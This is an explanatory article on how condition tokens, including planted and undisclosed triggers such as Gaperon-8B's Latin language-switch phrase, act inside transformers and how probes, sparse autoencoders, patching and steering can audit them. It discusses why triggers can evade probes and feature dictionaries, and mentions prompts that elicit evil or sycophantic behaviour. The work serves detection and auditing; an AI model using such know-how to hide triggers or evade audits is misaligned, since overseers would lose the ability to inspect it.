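# What a condition token does inside a language model, and whether its effect can be audited

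## What is a condition token, and what would it take to explain its effect?

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A condition token, or condition for short, is a token or short span in the prompt whose role is to select among the behaviours the model can produce. For example, one condition placed before a question can make the model answer in the manner of a Shakespearean actor, and another can make it answer with a table. Every word of a prompt changes the output at least a little, so a condition differs from other text in its role, and some cases will be borderline.

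An early example is the control code, a condition that developers attach to labelled text during training so that the model learns what sort of text follows it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model this way in *CTRL* (2019). Each training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a Reddit forum. The model therefore learned p(next token | earlier tokens, c), where c is the code, rather than the usual p(next token | earlier tokens). When prompted with "A knife", the trained model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider under the code Horror, and wrote a four-star review of a kitchen tool under the code Reviews.

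A system instruction is plain prose that a chatbot's operator places ahead of anything the user types. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) covers 407 leaked or reconstructed instructions from 62 vendors. Most of that text is operational specification, and much less of it concerns values or refusals. Operators also rewrite these instructions often. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several edits made within one week to the instruction behind xAI's "Ask Grok" function, and users could not see such changes.

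The other two kinds are reasoning-mode switches and triggers. A reasoning-mode switch is a short marker that selects whether the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A trigger is a condition that someone planted in training. Its effect is not apparent from its wording, and the trigger may be undisclosed. The open model Gaperon-8B has a harmless one, a three-word Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French.

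For an auditor, the main difference among the four is who knows about them. Developers document control codes. The operator knows the system instruction, but the user usually doesn't. A trigger may be known only to the person who planted it. An auditor therefore has to find out both what a given condition does and whether there are others that nobody mentioned. Testing outputs alone is a poor way to find unmentioned conditions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Examining the model's internals might help. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, because the experiments require access to the internals and the companies behind the largest systems keep theirs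 private. How far the findings apply to those systems is mostly unknown.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before a transformer does anything else, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often smaller than words: Gaperon's three Latin words come to nine tokens. The model then swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Gaperon-8B). That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, and each one does the same thing:

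stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason transformers lend themselves to dissection: a researcher can single out one contribution and ask what it did. (The equation doesn't show layer normalisation, a step that rescales the copy of the stream each attention or MLP block reads. The stream itself is not rescaled, so the sum still holds exactly.)

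An attention head moves information between positions. To update a position, the head computes a query for it, and a key for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the key's position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the larger one) transforms the stream at each position separately. A condition can therefore influence a later token only if some attention head carries information over from the condition's position. Because heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt.

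After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often subtract one logit from another, or one group's average logit from another's. For the Gaperon trigger, the natural measure is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, so a positive number means the model gives the French tokens higher scores on average. An activation is the numerical value of any internal component while the model processes a given input.

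### An effect is a difference between two runs

A single run with a condition in place says nothing about what the condition did. For that one needs another run, and a subtraction:

effect = M(run with the condition) − M(comparison run)

M can be any number measured from the run, such as a logit difference or the share of answers in French. Choosing the comparison run is harder. That run can omit the condition or replace it with neutral text, the condition's own tokens in scrambled order, or a look-alike that shares its topic or form but not its role. These comparisons measure different things and can give very different effects for the same condition.

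In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 open models with 20 system instructions and compared each layer's activations with those from a run with no instruction. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted the share of layers that scored below 0.95. Across the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, that share was 50.3% for instructions that assign a persona, 7.3% for safety instructions, and 4.9% for near-empty instructions, which ask for next to nothing. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Safety instructions therefore had a small effect compared with an empty prompt, but no detectable effect on this measure compared with neutral text.

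In the same experiment, Usama and Chang also tried an instruction with the opposite content, which told the model it had no restrictions. Its layer-by-layer profile correlated at 0.997 with that of the restrictive safety instructions, which suggests that the amount of change per layer doesn't distinguish an instruction to refuse from one to allow everything. Usama and Chang take the correlation to mean that both engage nearly identical pathways, but that seems too strong. A profile records how far each layer's activations moved but not in which direction, and the similarity score ignores rotations by design. Two instructions could therefore shift the same layers by the same amounts and still produce quite different activations.

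Comparing a trigger with a scrambled version of itself tests whether its effect depends on the order of its tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) measured the French-minus-English logit difference in Gaperon-8B on 100 prompts. The median was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 with its nine tokens in random order. The trigger's effect is therefore about 6.2 relative to no trigger and 6.0 relative to the scramble, so the tokens have almost no effect in random order. But the result depends on what is scrambled. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's three words and kept each word's tokens together, four of the five new orders still switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. If they had used shuffled words as their comparison,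 the measured effect would mostly have been close to zero, which could easily have suggested, wrongly, that the phrase was inert.

No single comparison is correct for every purpose. To interpret a figure for a condition's effect, readers need to know what the comparison run had in place of that condition.

### Reading activations

The simplest method that only observes the model is the probe, a basic classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. For example, a probe might take the residual stream at layer 12 and output "French" or "English". If it does well on examples it has not seen, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe alone cannot show whether later layers use the information, because the stream can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Usama and Chang's linear probes, for instance, could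 identify the category of an instruction at every layer, including the many layers whose activations the instruction had barely rearranged.

A flexible enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise. To check for this, researchers usually run a control task, where they train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its accuracy is very little evidence about the model.

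A probe's failure to detect a change is also hard to interpret. In Gaperon-8B, language probes classify text with the trigger as English through much of the middle of the network. Yet when Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the last position at those layers, the model stopped switching to French, so the switch depended on something there that the probes did not detect.

Attention maps, which show how much weight a head puts on each earlier token, are good for suggesting where to look, but heavy attention to the condition doesn't necessarily mean the condition matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers substituted very different attention patterns and got the same predictions. In others, removing heavily attended tokens had little effect, while removing lightly attended ones did serious damage.

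Researchers must name a property before they can train a probe for it, which nobody can do for an undisclosed trigger. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are attractive because they don't have this requirement. An SAE is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity among the directions, so most stay at zero for any given token. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. An auditor could then, in principle, look through the labelled features for something odd.

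In practice, an SAE's list of features is unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features reappear. A feature can also fail to activate where it should because a narrower feature covers that case. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word. Finding no sign of a trigger in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Until somebody intervenes on it, even a clean, well-labelled feature only describes what the activations contain.

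### Changing activations

To show that an internal component does something, one has to change it and watch the output. The most common way is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. It takes three runs. In the clean run the condition is in place, and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupt run the researcher destroys the condition, so that the output falls back to its default. The patched run repeats the corrupt one, except that at a single chosen place the stored clean activation overwrites the corrupt one. If the output moves back towards the clean result, that place carries something relevant. The share of the gap that one patch restores is called recovery:

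recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Suppose the French-minus-English logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 1 in the patched run. The patch raised the difference by 1 − (−2) = 3. The gap between the clean and corrupt runs is 4 − (−2) = 6, so the patch recovered 3/6, or 50%, of it.

A recovery of 50% means that this one overwrite closed half the gap, not that it located half the mechanism. Recoveries for different components need not add up to 100%, and a single one can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Barez and colleagues point out that the formula becomes useless when the clean and corrupt runs hardly differ. If the clean run gives −1.9 and the corrupt one −2, a patch that moves the output to −1.8 scores 200%. Other high scores are guaranteed by where the patch is made. Overwriting the entire stream at the last position after the last layer gives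 100% recovery for any condition, because the logits depend on nothing else.

The choice of comparison run matters here too, because there are several ways to destroy the condition. Kulumba and colleagues tried two on the same 30 prompts, replacing the trigger's vectors either with random noise or with the vectors of common English words such as "the" and "of". When they restored the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two methods differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

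The denominator could explain only a small part of that. The two corruptions leave the model at different starting points (medians of −0.9 and −2.4), but measured from the trigger's median of +5.5, this changes the gap only from about 6.4 to 7.9. The researchers think noise damages the trigger's positions so badly that the attention heads in the next few layers have nothing usable to combine, even with the last position restored. In 6 of 10 outputs they inspected, the model under noise produced gibberish such as repeated characters and code fragments. Anyone using noise alone would have concluded that layer 3 was unimportant.

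Ablation works in the opposite direction: the researcher starts from a run in which the condition works, removes one component and sees what is lost. Removing a component can mean setting its output to zero, replacing that output with its average over many inputs, or replacing it with its value from a corrupt run. Kadem and Zheng point out that zeroing can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the behaviour under study; using averages reduces that risk.

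Redundancy is a worse problem, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little while removing both changes a lot. A search that removes one head at a time would miss both. So a large drop after ablation is good evidence that a component was needed, but a small drop may only mean that another component can do the same job.

Usama and Chang used a test of this kind to argue that the layers their similarity score picks out causally affect the output. For each model, they took the five layers an instruction had changed most and the five it had changed least. They overwrote each set with activations from the run without an instruction and measured how much the share of code-like lines changed in answers to ten coding questions. In 16 of 17 models, overwriting the most-changed layers had the larger effect. This is some evidence for their claim, but it is weaker than it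 may appear. Overwriting the layers that differ most is also a bigger intervention, so some of the larger effect is to be expected from the method itself, and the margin needed to pass was only 0.01.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations instead of replacing them with copied ones. The steering vector, v, is the average activation over examples that show a behaviour minus the average over examples that don't. At run time, new activation = old activation + α × v, where α sets the strength of the steering. If refusals rise with α, then the direction of v has some causal influence on refusing. Steering can't show that the real condition works through the same direction. As Barez and colleagues note, the vector may act on several features at once or produce the behaviour through an unintended route, and a vector that works on one task or model may fail on another.

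### Four claims of rising strength

Explaining a condition could mean any of four things, and an auditor learns more from each than from the one before.

The weakest claim is that the condition is *readable*, meaning that a probe or an SAE feature can be used to determine from the activations whether the condition is present. An internal signal that reliably indicates this is a detector. A detector could trigger an alarm even if no one knew what the condition does.

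The next claim is that a component is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour fades when the component is removed. Barez and colleagues score this as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. If ablation cuts a score from 4 to 1, necessity is 75%. This formula works only if zero means "no behaviour", which isn't true of logit differences. In the example above, removing the condition's effect completely takes the score from 4 to −2, which gives a necessity of 150%. A necessity claim also needs controls, such as ablating random components of the same size and checking what else breaks. Corrupting the last position in Gaperon-8B stops the language switch, but Kulumba and colleagues found that it can also turn the output into nonsense, which is roughly what one would expect from removing something the model needs for everything.

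A component is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour by itself, which researchers can test in two ways. In the strict test, they keep only the component, replace everything outside it with reference values, and check how much of the behaviour remains. In the looser test, they transplant the component's activation into a run without the condition and check whether the behaviour appears. Because the rest of the network responds normally to the transplant, a component can pass the looser test while contributing only the first step of a long process. It isn't always clear which sense of "sufficient" a paper uses. A *causal handle* is an internal signal whose removal suppresses the conditioned behaviour or whose activation induces it.

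The claims are ordered by usefulness, but the more useful ones don't always imply the less useful ones. For example, the Gaperon trigger is necessary at layers where language probes can't detect it, and a component with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary.

The strongest claim is that the account is *predictive*, meaning complete enough to predict what the model will do on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose testing this by having people predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs with and without the explanation, then taking the difference in accuracy. Few accounts look ready for such a test. In the same survey, they estimate that the sets of components researchers isolate typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. The unexplained variance can include the cases an auditor most wants to know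 about. For example, someone who described the Gaperon trigger as a fixed nine-token string would have predicted the effect of the intact phrase correctly nearly every time, but would have been wrong when a user typed the same three words in another order.

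## What does a model learn when it is trained with condition tokens?

A model trained on labelled text learns p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its label c, where an ordinary model learns p(x). Written out for a whole text, that probability is a product of predictions of one token at a time:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The rest of the training can stay the same. The label appears in every factor, including the first, so it affects even the prediction of the first word, which an ordinary model has to make without any context.

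In CTRL, every training sequence began with its source's code, even when the sequence started in the middle of a document. For one collection of web pages, Keskar and colleagues also kept each page's address in front of its text, and the model learned the structure of the addresses. They invented three CNN addresses, identical except for the year, for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. (In the 2007 story, Bush meets Tony Blair, who had left office that June.) No such pages existed, so the model had learned more than which text belonged to which address. These single examples don't show how often an invented address works.

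### Tokens for good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the same method to train a model on text people dislike without having it produce such text. They tried this on offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code, using models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

The researchers first cut each document into sentences, or into lines if it was code. An automatic scorer then rated every segment. For offensive language, they used Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Segments that scored well enough to meet a threshold got a "good" token in front of them, and the others got a "bad" token. A random 1% of segments got neither. Labelling single segments worked much better than labelling whole documents. To generate text, the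 researchers gave the model the good token first. For offensive language and personal information, they also set the probability of both tokens to zero after that.

Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way and 0.0011 for the one prompted with the good token. This is a large drop, but Detoxify supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the result would not reveal any blind spots it has. Discarding low-scoring documents before training also worked well, but it reduced the model's general ability more than the tokens did on two of the three tasks. Adding the tokens only for the second half of training was also worse. On personal information, that model scored 0.0018, against 0.0013 for one trained with tokens throughout.

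The good token did not make the model safe against hostile prompts. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts meant to provoke bad output, and the output got worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. This is not very surprising, because the model still learned from the bad sentences as examples of what follows the bad token. Inoculation prompting, a later method, trains an unwanted trait under a label so that the trait doesn't appear elsewhere. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that this trait, too, still appears when the label is present.

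Blocking the tokens during generation mattered because the researchers had trained the model to predict them along with the text. The model had therefore also learned p(c | text so far), the probability that the next segment will be good or bad, and could have written a bad token into its own output. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses this second ability. It inserts a warning tag at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe text. During generation, a search procedure steers away from continuations that make the tag likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) points out that the training loss can stay the same because the model predicts the tag as ordinary text.

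### What a condition token settles

A model without labels still has to deal with the fact that its training data comes from many sources. Suppose a text could have come from any of several hidden sources, f. By the rules of probability, the best prediction of the next token is then a weighted average over them:

p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) × p(f | context)

The first factor is how likely the next text is under each source, and the second is how likely each source is given the text so far. If a condition token names the source and was always correct in training, p(f | context) is 1 for that source and 0 for all others, so only that source's term remains in the sum.

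Suppose the data has only two sources, Reddit and Wikipedia, in equal amounts. A text opens with three words, each four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia. If we treat the words as independent once the source is known, each multiplies the odds by four, so the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favour of Reddit. The model then predicts another word, which has a probability of 4% on Reddit and 1% on Wikipedia.

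| What the model has seen | Odds, Reddit to Wikipedia | Probability of Reddit | Probability of the further word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2.5% |
| One word | 4 to 1 | 80% | 3.4% |
| Two words | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 3.8% |
| Three words | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 3.95% |
| Reddit token, no words | Settled | 100% | 4% |

The token raises the prediction from 2.5% to 4% when there is no text, but only from 3.95% to 4% after three words that suggest the source. So a condition can have a large effect before a neutral prompt and almost none before a prompt that already reveals its source. Someone who tested the Reddit token only on obvious Reddit posts could easily conclude that it does nothing.

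The same arithmetic runs in reverse. Keskar and colleagues used CTRL to estimate which source a given text most resembles:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

CTRL gives every source the same prior p(c) when ranking the likely sources of a text, because the actual proportions of the training data favoured large sources too heavily. The method is fragile. For "Global warming is a lie." the top-ranked source was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum that explains things in simple terms. The method also needs a list of the codes, so it cannot be used for undisclosed conditions.

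The mixture equation describes an ideal predictor. A trained model may approximate the left-hand side without computing the two factors on the right separately, and the equation does not cover combinations of condition token and text that never occurred in the training data. For example, Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL its code for a political forum followed by a few words of French, a pairing they did not find in the training data. The model continued in French with a post about American politics, which, strictly speaking, no source in the mixture would have produced.

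### Do labels help a model that later runs without them?

More recent work mostly uses labels to make training more efficient, and the finished model usually runs without them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. They computed the loss only on the page's own text, because training the model to predict the domain names slightly hurt its later performance.

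A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained like this on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training on the same amount. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Scores rise slowly at this stage, so a one-point improvement corresponds to a large saving in data. Gao and colleagues had the compute for only one run per setting, though they argue that the variation between runs should be small. They also found gains at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

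The cooldown was essential. A model trained with domain names in front of every document averaged only 50.3 when tested without them, far below the ordinary model, apparently because it had come to depend on the names.

Labels also kept their influence after the cooldown. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before commonsense questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, it fell to 53.6%. A model can therefore finish its training on plain text, work normally without labels, and still respond to them. An auditor cannot treat the absence of labels in the last stage as evidence that the model has stopped responding to them.

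Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, the same one for every page from that domain. The average without labels at test time was still 56.7, so the words in the label contributed nothing measurable to this benefit. The labels only had to mark which documents belonged together. When the labels gave only the ending of the domain, such as "org", the average fell to 56.2, presumably because such groups are too broad.

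Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) had trouble getting the same result. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, comparing full web addresses, a quality score from 0 to 5, and labels for topic and format. Instead of using a cooldown, they left the label empty for 10% of the documents throughout training. Only the web addresses helped. The model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's performance at 100 billion. But when they tried Gao and colleagues' cooldown recipe on the same data, it did no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, model and test software may explain why their result differed.

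Labels that don't speed up training can still steer. In the same study, a suitable topic and format label in front of the test questions raised the average from 46.7 to 47.5 for the model trained with such labels. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also amplified a label's effect during generation:

logits used = logits without label + γ × (logits with label − logits without label)

The term in brackets measures the label's effect as the difference between the outputs of two runs. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary conditioned output, and higher values exaggerate the label's effect.

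In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) asked whether quality and topic labels had failed because they were too coarse. They kept the model size and data the same but used finer labels: a two-digit quality score, and free-form descriptions of topic and format instead of 576 fixed combinations. They also tried five new tokens that were the same for every document.

| Label in front of each document in training | Average over nine benchmarks |
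|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free-form | 47.3 |
| Five tokens, always the same | 47.1 |

The figures for settings that beat ordinary training are averages over three runs. The finer labels did better in both cases, and the two-digit quality score reached the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, as the web addresses did. The tokens in the last row never change, so they carry no information about the document and can't narrow down its source. Yet they produced an improvement of 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the web address. Some of the benefit of labels may therefore not come from conditioning as the mixture equation describes it.

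Large models now use such labels too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model with 11 billion active parameters, was trained on documents that each began with a readable string giving the content type, language, domain and source. At first the model was also trained to predict the string, but later the string was dropped from the loss. The stated reason, presented as a hypothesis, was that the model had by then learned to use it.

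### When the label is missing and the text is short

Real web text has no known list of sources, so it is hard to tell whether a model has identified a text's source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using artificial languages. The researchers generated each sequence from one of 32 context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with two or three others. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with one of two options chosen at each level (2⁵ = 32). Labels in front of a sequence showed none, one, three or all five of these choices. The researchers blanked out the labels in half of the training sequences.

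They then gave each model the start of a sequence, without labels, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically. With five tokens, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, the model trained with three labels succeeded 7% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never succeeded. With ten tokens, their success rates were 83%, 88% and 74%. With 25 or more tokens, the differences were small.

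Linear probes on the activations gave similar results. After five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar at about chance level, while probes on the unlabelled model did clearly better. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

A possible reason is that, by the mixture equation, a model needs both p(next | context, f) and p(f | context) to continue an unlabelled text. Training on labelled sequences gives it practice only at the first, because the label already supplies f. Higuchi and colleagues explain their results similarly, and add that labelled training makes the model better at the first task, which should help once the prompt is long enough to identify the source.

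The damage is much clearer than the benefit in Higuchi and colleagues' data. At 25 tokens, the model with one label scored 88% against 82% for the unlabelled one, but at 50 tokens the model with all five labels was slightly behind, at 82% against 83%. Their explanation also fits poorly with another result. When tested without labels, all the models predicted the next token about equally well on average, and their losses differed by no more than 0.0005 at each of the five positions the researchers list. Higuchi and colleagues think the worse inference and the better use of the source cancel out, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two to cancel almost exactly at every position, including the early ones where inference was worst. There is probably another cause, perhaps the way small errors build up over a generated sequence.

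Some evidence suggests that the same pattern occurs in natural text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that the model trained with web addresses beat the ordinary one by 1.1 points when the prompt included five solved examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. They take this as confirmation that longer prompts help the model infer the source. They may be right, but solved examples also show the model the expected answer format, so prompt length is not the only difference.

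### What changed inside the model?

This evidence is mainly about which labels help, how much data they save and what happens without them. Much less is known about how the labels affect the model's internal computation. Gao and colleagues guess that the model may learn to give more weight to documents from useful sources, or that the labels may lead it to form better-organised representations of the data. They say they have no mechanistic understanding of the benefit.

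The second guess has some support from probes. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained probes to predict a document's topic, quality or author from the activations, with no label in the prompt. Accuracy was lowest for the ordinary model on all three, and finer topic labels gave modestly but consistently better results than coarse ones. The position of the probes may explain the apparent conflict with Higuchi and colleagues, whose probes failed after five tokens. Fan and Hashemi's probes used activations up to 100 tokens into a document, by which point an unlabelled text usually contains plenty of clues. They were also small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear classifiers, although the same kind of probe was used for every model in the comparison.

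Attention was a poor guide to which parts of the label improved training. In the model trained with web addresses, much of the attention to the label went to the address's fixed opening, the part before the domain name, which carries no information about the page. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues then trained a model with only that opening as the label, and it averaged 46.6, no better than ordinary training. Using only the domain name gave 47.2, and using only the rest of the address gave 46.9, although both parts had received relatively little attention. Initial tokens often attract attention without contributing much, a pattern known as an attention sink.

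Web addresses also made the training loss fall faster. The same researchers attribute this to copying, since the end of an address often summarises the page and the model can reuse its words. But they report that the loss fell about as fast with the fixed opening alone, which gives the model nothing to copy. They conclude that they still don't clearly understand why labels work, and probes and attention maps alone could not have explained it.

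## How does a condition token affect the tokens that come after it?

A condition at the start of a prompt can affect a word hundreds of tokens later, but only through attention heads. These heads use information only from the current position and earlier ones, so nothing after a condition can change the condition's own activations. If the condition comes first in the prompt, as a control code does, its keys and values are the same whatever the user types next. The queries at later positions depend on what the user types, and they help determine how much information each position receives from the condition.

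### One attention head

Take a head that can draw on just two tokens: an existing token with the value (1, 0) and a condition with the value (0, 1). Without the condition, the head outputs (1, 0) at every later position, because there is only one value to average. Now suppose the query at one position weights the condition 3 to 1 over the existing token. The weights must sum to 1, so they are 0.75 and 0.25:

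0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 1) = (0.25, 0.75)

At another position, the query weights the condition and the existing token 1 to 9, and the output is (0.9, 0.1). The condition shifts the first output by (−0.75, 0.75) and this one by (−0.1, 0.1), a 7.5-fold difference, although its key and value are the same both times. Attention weights are exponentials of the match between query and key, so modest differences in the match produce large differences in weight. The condition's score must be 1.1 higher than the existing token's for a ratio of 3 to 1, and 2.2 lower for a ratio of 1 to 9.

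For a single head, with everything else held fixed, the general rule is:

shift = w × (v − o)

w is the share of attention that the condition receives, v is its value, and o is what the head would have output without it. Both w and o vary by position. Where o is already (0, 1), the output would not shift even if the condition received all of the attention. So within one head, the shift can differ between positions in direction as well as size.

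An attention head that reads the condition token adds its output to the residual stream at a later position, and heads in the next layer can then read the condition from either position. After a few layers, many positions may hold some information about it. The condition can also affect later tokens through the text the model generates. If it makes the model begin its answer with "Sorry", that word becomes part of the context and makes a refusal more likely, even if no head attends to the condition again. If the condition spans several tokens, early heads may have to combine them first, as seems to happen with the Gaperon trigger.

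### The effect of a prompt as a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt adds at each token. They had a model write a response under a steering prompt, such as an instruction to be sycophantic, and then ran that same response through the model with and without the prompt:

effect at a token = activation with the prompt − activation without it

The words are identical in both runs, so the difference leaves out whatever the prompt achieved by changing earlier words of the response.

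They calculated this in two ways. The accumulated effect compares two complete runs, so at layer 16 it includes everything that layers 1 to 16 did with the prompt. The local effect isolates a single layer. To measure it, they computed the layer's output twice from the activations that the prompt produced one layer below, but the second time they replaced the activations at the prompt's own positions with unsteered ones. The difference between the two outputs is what the layer takes directly from the prompt. What it takes from other tokens that already carry the condition is the same both times, so it cancels.

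Heyman and Vandeputte found that the strength of a prompt's effect varies from token to token. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy had a large effect on some tokens and almost none on others. The effect was consistently larger at sentence markers and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. Other traits and models gave similar results. Many steering methods instead add one fixed vector at every token, which would match a prompt's accumulated effects in a given layer only if those effects all had the same direction and strength.

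The local effects were also uneven across layers. In all three models, the prompt had almost no local effect beyond the first few tokens of the question at some layers, but affected many tokens at the layers in between. For 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work had selected for steering was either the last one with a large local effect or the one right after it. That makes sense if most of the direct reading from the prompt is over by then.

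Heyman and Vandeputte therefore replaced the assumption of equal strength with a weaker one, that the strength at each token depends only on that token's activation before steering. The attention rule partly supports this, because a head computes its query from the receiving token's activation. But the assumption can't be exactly true even for one head, because the condition's share of attention also depends on how well the query matches every other key in the context.

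### Can a simple formula replace the prompt?

They then built what they call prompt steering replacement models, which remove the prompt and change the activations instead:

new activation = old activation + α × λ × z

λ = max(0, u · old activation + b)

The vector z is the same for every token, λ sets its strength at each token, and α sets its overall strength. The researchers trained z, u and b on examples, either to imitate the activations the prompt produced or to make the prompted response more likely. They mostly kept only examples where the prompt had worked, so a replacement could in principle do better than the prompt.

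A language model judged how strongly each response showed the relevant trait on a benchmark of three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). The table compares the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. All four replacements were trained to imitate activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
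| One layer, equal strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, equal strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Varying the vector's strength from token to token helped a lot when the vector was added at one layer, but made little difference when it was added at all layers. The model may redistribute some of a constant vector's effect across tokens itself. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at layer 16, the pattern of changes across tokens had begun to resemble the prompt's by layer 26. Good scores for a constant vector are therefore poor evidence that the prompt affects every token equally.

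Formatting instructions were harder to replace. On a version of the benchmark IFEval with 12 types of instruction, prompting Gemma-2-9B produced the right format 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best replacement. The best replacements beat prompting on two of the other three models, but only slightly on one of them. Five of the 12 types take an argument, such as the number of sections to write, which a replacement with one vector per type cannot represent. For several types, the imitation error barely fell during training. That small drop is the clearest evidence against the single-direction assumption, because it suggests that those prompts change activations in ways that no single vector captures at any strength.

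The third benchmark, AxBench, covers 500 concepts for each of two models and scores responses from 0 to 2. The all-layer replacement scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, the replacement also made answers noticeably less relevant to the question. In a single layer of the larger model, a constant vector did as well as a varying one (0.903 and 0.900). The benchmark probably favours single directions, because its concepts come from SAE features, each of which is a direction in layer 20 of the same model.

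Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the changes in activations, because a replacement can produce good behaviour without resembling the prompt internally. They divided the size of the mismatch by the size of the prompt's own effect, so that 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the single-layer methods went above 1 at the layer where they intervened and fell below it later. The all-layer replacement did much better, and from layer 10 onwards it was closer to the prompt than other instructions for the same trait were. It had an advantage because it was trained to minimise this kind of error, but the result also means that prompts with much the same purpose can change activations in fairly different ways.

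### Can one altered token stand in for a condition?

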